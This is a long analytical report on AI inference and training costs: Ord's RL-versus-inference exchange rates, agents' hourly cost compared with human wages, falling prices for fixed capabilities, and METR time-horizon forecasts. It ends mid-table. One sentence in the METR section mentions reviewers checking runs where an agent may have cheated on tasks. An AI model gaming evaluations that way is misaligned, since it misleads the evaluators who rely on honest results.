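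Much of the disagreement is about how to classify the mode without extended reasoning. Ho and Berg report that Sonnet 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as the older model even without extended reasoning, which adds 10 to 20 times more. At 30 points per tenfold increase, the extra tokens in the mode without extended reasoning would be worth 9 to 14 points, so counting that mode's whole gain as training includes some of the benefit of longer answers. Ord's method avoids this by comparing the models at the same length. The two analyses also use different units, so their shares would not match exactly even if they otherwise agreed.

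Ord's evidence covers one pair of models from one company on three tests that reward reasoning. If Sonnet 3.7 came from a better base model than he assumed, some of the gain at equal length did not come from reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning's share would be even smaller than he estimated. He couldn't compare one generation of reasoning models with the next, which is more important, because public models differ in too many other ways.

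The shares also don't measure what would have happened without reinforcement learning. Ord says the training taught the model to use much longer answers productively. Without it, 30 times more tokens would have added much less. His split is best read as showing how much of the improvement a user has to pay for on each question, and for that purpose it is more convincing than Ho and Berg's.

The split may not apply to AI agents, because they may use some of their extra tokens for larger tasks, which Redwood Research does not count as inference scaling.

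### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of the argument. It agrees that more inference often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, and that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs. It disputes the 10,000 figure and how long the cost burden will last. The duration depends on how fast a given level of capability gets cheaper.

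Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply to such tasks. A formula that adds separate gains from training and inference implies that enough inference can always replace training, but more inference stops helping once a model plateaus. The exchange rate holds at best in the range where both the old and the new model still improve with more inference.

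Epoch AI considers the data thin, because Ord read slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. The labelled version of the o1 charts supplies the relative scale, but there are still only a few points. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its training methods, data or base model changed as it scaled up training, and one exam can't show how reinforcement learning scales on other tasks.

According to a footnote, inference may do better than Ord says, because he left out methods such as choosing the best of many attempts. OpenAI's results for o1 give some reason to doubt this. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74 percent on AIME with one attempt, 83 percent with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000. That is 5 to 6 points per tenfold increase in attempts, far below the 30 points in Ord's rule, though o1 was already near the top of the test,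 where gains are harder to get.

#### Better algorithms and a steeper slope

Epoch AI's strongest objection is that the slope can change. Reasoning training was a small part of OpenAI's costs when it made o1 and o3, so the company had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI thinks better algorithms, and especially better and more varied training tasks, have probably steepened the curve since. It cites the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which one training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used.

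Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training language models on mathematics problems that a program could check. Most of the runs used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading models. The team measured the share of 1,000 held-out problems that the model solved as training went on, and fitted the curve

pass rate = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

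Here *C* is training compute, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

The experiments support the claim that recipes matter. Some methods that looked better at small scale did worse at large scale. In an early version of the set-up, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. The combined recipe, ScaleRL, had a higher ceiling and better efficiency than the established recipes it was compared with.

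The same curves also suggest that adding compute alone to reinforcement learning eventually brings little further gain. The team estimated *B* at about 2 for ScaleRL in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours. At that value, a model needs about nine times more compute to go from 10 to 90 percent of its total gain, since (81)^(1/2) = 9. That rise is much steeper than Ord's line, but the gains nearly stop afterward. The curve describes one model on one fixed set of problems. OpenAI's line over four orders of magnitude probably combines several models, recipes and sets of problems, so the two slopes measure different things.

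Khatri and colleagues found two ways to raise the ceiling besides changing the algorithm. Letting the 8-billion-parameter model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final score, which fits Ord's view that much of the benefit comes through longer outputs. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the small one while using a sixth of the reasoning-training compute. The gains from reinforcement learning therefore depend on the starting model, and scaling pre-training and reinforcement learning together should do better than Ord's separate exchange rates imply.

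#### How much a steeper slope would change

If reinforcement learning had twice the slope Ord measured, it would scale as well as inference, and both of his headline numbers would be much smaller. The table shows by how much, and how long a developer that started with equal amounts of pre-training and reasoning training would need to reach a GPT-sized step. It assumes that total training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI uses, and that all the growth goes to reasoning training.

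| Slope of reasoning training relative to inference | Training equal to 100 times more inference | Training equal to one GPT-sized step | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (Ord) | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 9.5 years |
| Two-thirds | 1,000 times | 32,000 times | 7 years |
| Equal | 100 times | 1,000 times | 4.5 years |

Ord's figures of 10,000 and 1,000,000 are the weakest part of his argument, because a modest change in slope would cut them by several orders of magnitude. His practical conclusion is more robust. Even in the most favourable row, a company that reached equality in July 2025, as xAI's chart suggested xAI had, would not get a GPT-sized step from reinforcement-learning compute alone until early 2030. The same growth would multiply pre-training compute by 100 in under three years, provided the developer could find enough useful data. Reinforcement learning could still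 bring larger gains sooner through better algorithms and training tasks, and Epoch AI expects the gains to come from these.

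## What AI agents cost beside human workers

If future gains come mostly from inference, as Ord expects, buyers will pay for them on every task. The most they will pay depends on what the work is worth, and the best guide to that is often what a person would charge. On ARC-AGI-1 the comparison was easy because people solved the same puzzles for a few dollars. Few people had made this comparison for agents that write software. In December 2025, Ord wrote that most people, himself included, had little idea whether an hour's work from an agent cost cents or hundreds of dollars.

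### Sweet spots and saturation points

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the model's 50 percent time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The horizon is measured in the time a skilled human would need, however long the model runs. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of two hours. If an attempt at a two-hour task cost $10, the hourly cost would be $5, even if the model finished in ten minutes.

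Ord estimated each model's hourly cost from a chart in METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizon each model had reached at each level of spending. METR's total spending on each model would be misleading, because its runs sometimes continue far past the point where performance stops improving. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so every constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found the line with the lowest hourly cost that touched the model's curve, and he called the point of contact the sweet spot.

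If a model reaches a time horizon of *h* by spending *c*, its hourly cost is *c*/*h*. Economists call the percentage growth in *h* for each 1 percent growth in *c* an elasticity. More spending lowers the hourly cost until the elasticity falls to 1 and raises it once the elasticity is below 1, so the sweet spot is where the elasticity equals 1. Ord describes this as the point where marginal returns start to diminish, but strictly it is where average returns peak. Marginal returns start to diminish somewhat earlier.

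The saturation point is where the elasticity has fallen to 0.1, meaning that 10 percent more spending adds only 1 percent to the task length. Ord acknowledges that this threshold is arbitrary. The cost of an extra hour of task length is the average hourly cost divided by the elasticity, so at the saturation point an extra hour costs ten times the average.

### Ord's reading of METR's chart

| Worker | Where on the curve | Hourly cost |
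|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | any task length | $120 at best |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

At its lowest hourly cost, each model was cheaper than a person. Those lowest costs varied by a factor of 100 across the models, compared with a factor of about 15 for their horizons. Hourly cost rose steeply as a model approached its limit. GPT-5 cost about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one. Over that range, each tenfold increase in spending roughly doubled the task length.

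These are prices per attempt, and at its 50 percent horizon the model fails half the time. If a buyer can recognise a failure at no cost and then hires a person to do the task, the buyer pays on average for the agent plus half the person's fee. Trying the agent first therefore saves money only if the agent costs less than $60 an hour. At the top of their ranges, GPT-5 cost twice that and o3 almost six times that. Ord adds that in some jobs a failed attempt is much worse than no attempt.

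He also found a weak but clear tendency for models with longer horizons to have higher hourly costs, at both sweet spots and saturation points. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that unsustainable growth in inference compute is driving part of METR's time-horizon trend. If so, practical use will lag further behind the trend over time, because buyers must wait for prices to fall before they can afford to use agents at each new horizon.

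The growth in AI agents' hourly cost is unsustainable because buyers have no reason to pay more than a person would charge for the same work. A rise from $0.40 to $120 an hour is about 2.5 orders of magnitude, and developers can make that increase only once.

### How firm the dollar figures are

The OpenAI figures are the least certain. METR's prices for those models were still estimates based on what o1 cost, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3 would cost $8 an hour at its sweet spot and $70 at its full horizon, well below the human wage. The correction would divide all of a model's hourly costs by the same number, so GPT-5's would still rise ninefold between 45-minute and two-hour tasks.

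Ord had few models to work with and did not calculate a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date. Some of the curves stay flat and then jump at the end because the model did not submit its answer until its budget had nearly run out. It was probably making progress during the flat stretch, so the chart overstates what it needed to spend. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) notes that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. To learn what an agent can do on a small budget, a tester should therefore tell it the budget in advance rather than stop a long run early.

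METR later published a similar chart that covers more models and measures spending in tokens instead of dollars. Ord found the same link between horizon and spending there. The gap between OpenAI's models and the others was smaller, which supports his suspicion about the prices. Newer models were not always more efficient, since o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 with small token budgets.

### Greenblatt's reply: longer tasks need more tokens

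Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, disputed Ord's conclusion in February 2026. He counts higher spending as inference scaling only if it rises relative to what a human would cost for the same task. A person charges eight times as much for eight hours of work as for one, without having become less efficient. Greenblatt argues that spending on tokens also rises in proportion to the length of the task over much of a model's range.

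In the invented example below, a human charges $120 an hour, the price of tokens is constant, and each model works on the longest task it can do.

| | Older model | Newer model, same share | Newer model, larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task in human hours | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of a human | $120 | $960 | $960 |
| Cost of the agent | $12 | $96 | $384 |
| Agent's cost as a share of the human's | 10% | 10% | 40% |
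| Agent's hourly cost | $12 | $12 | $48 |

In the middle column, the agent's total cost and token use have risen eightfold, but it still costs 10 percent as much as a human. Developers could repeat this eightfold increase many times. The next model could do 64-hour tasks for $768, and the buyer would still save 90 percent.

In the last column, total cost has risen 32-fold. The longer task accounts for a factor of eight, and only the remaining factor of four is inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense. Another fourfold rise of that kind would take the agent from 40 to 160 percent of the human cost.

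Greenblatt's share is Ord's hourly cost divided by the human wage, so both track the same quantity. Ord notes that if task lengths and costs both triple each year, agents stay at the same multiple of human cost. Greenblatt's distinction is a good objection to citing rising token counts as proof of a cost limit, but Ord's measure already accounts for task length.

Ord and Greenblatt disagree about whether the hourly cost of AI agents has risen from one model to the next. Greenblatt suspects that during 2025 it mostly hadn't, and that new models did longer tasks at about the same share of human cost. He excepts some advances, such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably did depend on spending much more relative to a human. He illustrated his argument with made-up curves, which clarify the question but aren't evidence for his answer. In a comment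 on the Redwood Research post, Ord replied that METR's real curves rise even faster at first than Greenblatt had assumed, with some horizons growing as the fifth power of spending. He thought this strengthened the case for treating the early part of a curve separately from the later part, where returns are poor.

Some evidence from outside the exchange fits Greenblatt's picture of progress. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on six tests. On all six, newer models solved tasks that older ones could not. On five, they also solved tasks within their reach more consistently. They used significantly fewer tokens on such tasks in every test except FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. New models therefore mostly extended the range of tasks that agents can do. The study didn't compare the cost of those tasks with human wages, so it can't show whether agents did the newly solved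 tasks more cheaply than people would.

### Tokens for a minute, an hour and a week

Across AISI's 289 software and hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with human time as a power law, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

If an agent's token use scales with human time raised to the power *k*, its tokens per human hour scale with time to the power *k* − 1. When *k* = 1, which is Greenblatt's case, the agent's cost as a share of the human cost stays the same as tasks get longer. The share falls with task length if *k* is below 1. It rises if *k* is above 1, as Ord fears.

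AISI's examples don't fit its exponent, *k*. It roughly estimates thousands of tokens for one minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies human time by 60 and tokens by about 1,000, which gives *k* = 1.7. Going from an hour to a 40-hour week multiplies time by 40 and tokens by about 1,000, which gives *k* = 1.9. The token figures are loose, but even 9,000 tokens for a minute and one billion for a week would give a *k* of about 1.5.

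The exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 might instead describe how human time grows with tokens. Tokens would then grow as human time to the power 1.0 to 1.4, which is closer to the examples. AISI gives the exponent in a footnote that doesn't name the variable and describes the work as forthcoming. The abstract of *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a related paper by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, gives no exponent. The ambiguity greatly affects cost estimates for long tasks. The table assumes that a one-hour task takes one million tokens at $1 per million, so the task costs 0.8 percent of a human's $120.

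| Reading of AISI's result | *k* | Tokens for a 40-hour task | Cost as a share of the human's $4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.7 applies to human time | 0.7 | 13 million | 0.3% |
| Exponent of 1.0, either reading | 1.0 | 40 million | 0.8% |
| Exponent of 0.7 applies to tokens | 1.43 | 194 million | 4% |
| AISI's examples | 1.87 | 1 billion | 21% |

AISI's chart plots tokens against human time, and AISI states that compute scales in proportion to human time. Both suggest that the upper two rows are the right reading. On that reading, the result favours Greenblatt's view, because agents don't become more expensive relative to people as tasks get longer. On the other reading, it somewhat favours Ord's, although a week's work by an agent would still cost a small fraction of a person's salary. Even if the work took a billion tokens, the agent would be cheaper than the person until the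 price reached $4.80 per million tokens, or $2.40 if the agent failed half the time and the buyer then hired a person.

#### Why the real slope may be steeper

AISI fitted its line to the cheapest successful run for each task. When testers cap spending, they miss successes that would have cost more than the cap, and AISI notes that caps cut off the longest tasks first. The long tasks left in the data are the unusually cheap ones, which would flatten the line. The examples may also describe ordinary runs, which cost more than the cheapest. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, where a model must rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

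The slope is also steep on short tasks because the agent program typically sends the model the whole history of the task again at every step, and token budgets usually count that input. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 10 steps uses 55,000 tokens and a run of 100 steps uses about 5 million, almost 100 times as many. The growth slows once the program starts replacing old text with a summary, which McFadyen and colleagues did whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. After that, the number of tokens per step is capped, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the work. Developers also usually charge much less for text the model has just read, so the bill rises less steeply than the token count.

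Ord's essay contains another rough check. Over seven years, the horizon of the best models grew from a few seconds to a few hours, or about 3,600-fold, while the tokens they used per task grew about 100,000-fold. That gives *k* = 1.4, or about 28 times more tokens per hour of human work. These models were run up to their limits, whereas AISI counted the fewest tokens needed. The models also differed greatly in size and price, so a 28-fold rise in tokens doesn't mean a 28-fold rise in dollars.

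Such trends also poorly predict what a single job will cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between human difficulty ratings and the number of tokens an agent used on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench.

When two tasks had different difficulty ratings, the one rated harder used more tokens only about two times in three. About 7 percent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Most of these tasks cover a much narrower range of lengths than AISI's, so a trend that is clear across tasks lasting from a minute to a day can be faint across tasks of up to an hour.

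### Pushing one model towards its limit

Comparisons across tasks and models don't show how cost changes when a buyer wants the same model to do longer work. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted one recent model's 80 percent time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The horizon grew sixfold for a twentyfold increase in tokens, an elasticity of about 0.6. The maximum number of tokens per human hour therefore rose from 3.75 million to 12.5 million. This model was past its sweet spot but far from saturation, and its hourly cost was rising as Ord describes.

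Agents also slow down on long, open-ended problems, where there is always a better solution to find. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates agents and people on a single Elo scale, the system chess uses to turn wins and losses into a rating. It proves that if an agent makes independent attempts and keeps the best one, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points to its rating. On four benchmarks, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did no better than this baseline once they had summarised their history a few times. Expert human contestants in programming competitions improved faster than the baseline. If this holds more widely, people gain on agents as the budget grows, even where agents start well ahead.

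METR has proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which it still does at least as well as a human given the same money. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, human contestants spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, including the cost of experiments, labour and tokens.

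To illustrate the expenditure horizon, suppose an agent gains 2 percent for every tenfold increase in spending above $100. With $1,000, the agent gains 2 percent and the human gains 0.4 percent. With $10,000, both gain 4 percent, so the expenditure horizon is $10,000. Above that amount, the human gains more for the same money.

A sensible buyer would stop using the agent well before that. Once spending passes about $2,170, the next 1 percent improvement costs more from the agent than the $2,500 it costs from a human. By then the agent has produced a 2.7 percent improvement that would have cost almost $6,700 in human work, so the buyer has saved about $4,500 and should pay people for any further improvement. Although the agent's returns have diminished throughout, its average cost per 1 percent is still only a third of the human's. A rising hourly cost therefore limits how much of a job a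 buyer gives to an agent well before the agent stops being worth using at all.

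## How fast a given capability gets cheaper

Ord's hourly costs are for models that were the best available when they came out. In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI objected that these figures leave out how much cheaper the same work becomes afterwards. The relevant measure is the price of a fixed capability, which is the lowest cost of reaching a set level of performance at a given date. If this price falls quickly, a cost limit only delays when buyers can afford a result. Published estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year.

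### Why records cost more while old results get cheaper

The price of a fixed capability can fall while the cost of the best result rises, because the best result is at a higher level of performance than before. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next 1 percent of performance takes 100 times as much of it. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, although matching the old record now costs a tenth of what it did originally.

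Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, the team estimated the cost of running each model on GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time. The cost of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only five to seven data points per test.

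Higher spending explained about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond. On the other two tests, the best models' progress was only 12 to 14 percent faster than cost-adjusted progress. These results are hard to reconcile with Ord's finding that longer answers accounted for 92 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's gain on a mock AIME. However, Ord counted tokens for only one pair of models, and spending can understate growth in token use when token prices fall.

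### Where the savings come from

Chips get cheaper, but slowly. Gundlach and colleagues use the same rate as Ord's ARC-AGI forecast, about 1.4-fold a year.

Models that reach a given score also get smaller. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one (distillation) or build "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token. In an earlier draft of the study, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain that size matters because the arithmetic and memory traffic needed to produce a token both grow in proportion to the number of weights in use.

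Companies also learn to serve the same model more efficiently. One common method has a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped cut serving costs by 20 percent by rewriting the low-level code that runs its models. Willison (2026) noted that the input price of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had dropped to a fifth. A 20 percent saving explains little of that drop, so other savings or a thinner profit margin must explain the rest.

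The remaining saving comes from shorter reasoning. In an example Epoch AI gives from FrontierMath, scoring about 27 percent took roughly 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort in April 2025, and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 at low effort that December. Token use fell almost ninefold, but each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. That is equivalent to 5.2-fold a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's very rough overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold.

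Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate technical savings from competition by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Competition among hosts should keep the prices of these models close to cost. The ratio of the price drop for all models to the price drop for open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of shrinking profit margins. Dividing the open-weight figure by 1.4 to remove the contribution of chips leaves the contribution of better models and software.

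| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Implied effect of competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better models and software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The technical part is almost the same on both tests, and competition accounts for most of the difference between a 5-fold and a 12-fold fall. This matters for forecasts because margins can shrink only until prices reach cost, whereas technical progress can continue. The estimates are imprecise. The 90 percent confidence interval for open-weight models on the mock AIME is 1.9- to 11.3-fold. On SWE-bench Verified, the central estimate for all models was a 4.7-fold fall, but the interval includes a price rise.

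### Why the estimates disagree

The largest reported declines are usually in the price per token. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that this price falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, Stanford's AI Index found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. That is a fall of about 19-fold a year.

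Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. If a new reasoning model's tokens cost a tenth as much but it uses five times as many, the job still costs half as much. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. They also started later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and included almost ten times as many models per test. Epoch AI now considers its 2025 figures poor evidence on this question, because they ignore reasoning models and are probably unusually vulnerable to contamination, where test questions leak into training data.

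Estimates still disagree when they count the tokens used. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the cost of a given score on two coding tests halved about every two months, a 64-fold fall per year. Ruiloba Portilla's 73-fold estimate is also for the cost of running tests. The rate also varies with the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest.

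Epoch AI's *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, identified the cheapest model that reached each score on five tests of mathematics, science and game puzzles, accounting for the tokens each model used. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Costs fell 39 to 43 percent a quarter on the game puzzles, or roughly 7- to 9-fold a year, and 50 to 52 percent a quarter in mathematics, or roughly 16- to 19-fold a year.

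Their most dramatic example is the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, after a correction for guessing. It fell 725-fold in under 18 months, from $0.30 per question to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Pplware names the first model as o3, but the release date it gives, 31 January 2025, fits the smaller o3-mini. Few buyers would save this much, because the calculation assumes a user who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough.

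Zhu used a measure closer to what the whole market charges, estimating each model's capability from public benchmark scores and calculating how the listed price of a token changed at equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this price fell by about 40 percent a year, or 1.67-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The listed prices of individual models fell by only 7 percent a year. Nearly all the decline came from new models that were more capable than their predecessors but launched at similar prices. The price at equal capability did not decline in the first seven months of 2026.

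Averaging across the market doesn't fully explain why this figure is so low. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the token price still fell just 1.6- or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the threshold. A token price index also leaves out savings from shorter reasoning, which accounted for all the savings in the FrontierMath example.

Zhu tried to include those savings by pricing completed tasks, but whether the price rose or fell depended on when the series began. It rose 36 percent a year in the series starting in April 2025 and 120 percent in the one starting in September, and fell 38 percent a year in the one starting in March 2026. All three results are statistically compatible with no change. Zhu measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to every earlier month. In a November revision, Zhu withdrew the August version's finding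 on the price per task. The series cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate either.

| Estimate | Price it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Listed price per token at equal capability, across the market | 1.67-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given test score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of a given capability (rough estimate) | 5- to 10-fold |
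| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest cost of a given test score | 13-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* | Cost of a given score on coding tests | 64-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a given test score | 9- to 900-fold |

The middle rows are the most useful for estimating when a particular task will become affordable, because they account for the number of tokens the task takes and allow for buyers switching models.

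### From a rate to a waiting time

Suppose a system first completes a task at cost *C*₀, and buyers would pay at most *C*. If the price falls by a factor of *f* each year, the wait in years is

*T* = log(*C*₀ / *C*) / log *f*

Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The table gives the wait at other rates, including those from Zhu and from Emberson and Roodman.

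| Yearly fall | Years until $5,000 | Years until $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67-fold | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 13-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large disagreements about fast rates have little effect on the wait. Raising the annual fall in cost from 10-fold to 13-fold shortens the wait for the $500 task by about ten weeks, while lowering it from 3-fold to 1.67-fold lengthens the wait by almost five years. If costs fall fivefold a year, a tenfold error in the starting cost changes the wait by 1.4 years.

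The waits also get longer if each new record costs more than the last. If the cost of a record rises *g*-fold a year while the cost of a given capability falls *f*-fold, a buyer with a fixed budget needs 1 + log *g* / log *f* years to catch up with each year of progress at the frontier. With a threefold rise and a fivefold fall, that is 1.7 years. Across the ranges that Gundlach and colleagues found, it is between 1.5 and 2.8 years. Affordable AI would keep improving but fall further behind the best, as Ord expects. The gap would grow more slowly if newer models did longer and more valuable tasks, for which buyers would pay more.

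### Whether the falls will continue

The formula assumes a constant rate, but Emberson and Roodman found that costs fall more slowly as a capability ages. Across their five tests, the cost of reaching a score fell by an average of 66 percent a quarter when the score was new and 32 percent a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. If the quarterly rate slowed smoothly between the two and then stayed at 32 percent, the task would go from $50,000 to $500 in about 1.4 years, sooner than at a constant tenfold fall a year. Falling another hundredfold, to $5, would take 2.8 more years.

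A constant rate may therefore underestimate how fast prices fall just after a record is set and overestimate it later. The thousandfold price drops on ARC-AGI-1 within fourteen months also fit this pattern. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, though they didn't test this. Only three of the five tests clearly show the price decline slowing.

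Some of the fall may come from unsustainable prices. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that providers with spare capacity are selling inference below its marginal cost to win customers. If so, prices could rise again once the spare capacity is gone. But the argument depends on spare capacity, and Emberson and Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which suggests that any spare capacity is disappearing.

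Cheap models may also be worse than their scores suggest. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in price may be an artefact of the tests. A cheap model with the same score as an expensive one may still fail on work unlike the test. In such cases the formula gives the date when a cheap model matches the score, which may be well before a cheap model can do the job.

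Zhu's audit gives some idea of how much benchmark-specific training could matter. It could test nine of the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale, and six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with contamination. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but the estimated fall in token prices slowed to between 1.4- and 1.5-fold a year, compared with 1.7- to 2.4-fold before, depending on the statistical method. For the method that originally gave 1.7-fold, the slowdown is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Emberson and Roodman accept that developers train for popular tests but say this can't explain the whole fall in prices.

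Model size is the factor most likely to put a hard limit on how cheap a capability can get. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a number of parameters below which no amount of distillation produces a strong general agent. Distillation also needs a better model to imitate, so a slowdown in the inputs to frontier models would eventually reduce the savings from smaller models.

In a pessimistic case, the price of the $50,000 task falls fivefold a year until it reaches $5,000. After that, models can't shrink any further, serving methods stop improving and only cheaper chips lower the price. The first tenfold fall takes 1.4 years and the second takes 6.5, so the task reaches $500 after almost eight years, compared with about three without such a floor.

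## Forecasts drawn from the length of tasks AI can complete

Falling prices determine when buyers can afford a result that a model has already achieved. To predict what the best models will achieve next, many forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons, which track the models' plateaus with little adjustment for cost.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first estimates how long its tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR then runs each AI agent six times per task, and reviewers check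 runs in which the agent may have cheated.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/*β*).

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives about 4 hours at 80 percent. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, *β* is 1, and the curve implies these success rates:

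| Length of task in human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |
| 167 hours (one work-month) | 9% |

A model's odds of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

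The people METR times also start with little context. METR's two-hour tasks are therefore ones that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and an engineer who knew the project might finish them much sooner. A task must also be one connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### From 16 hours to a work-month

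In METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Using a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set. In March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

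AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates a middle rate from METR's 80 percent horizons, which doubled every 4.2 months from o1-preview onward, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

The table starts from a task length of 16 hours in mid-March 2026. A work-month is 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year, so reaching it takes a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings.

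| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon on 1 December 2026 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
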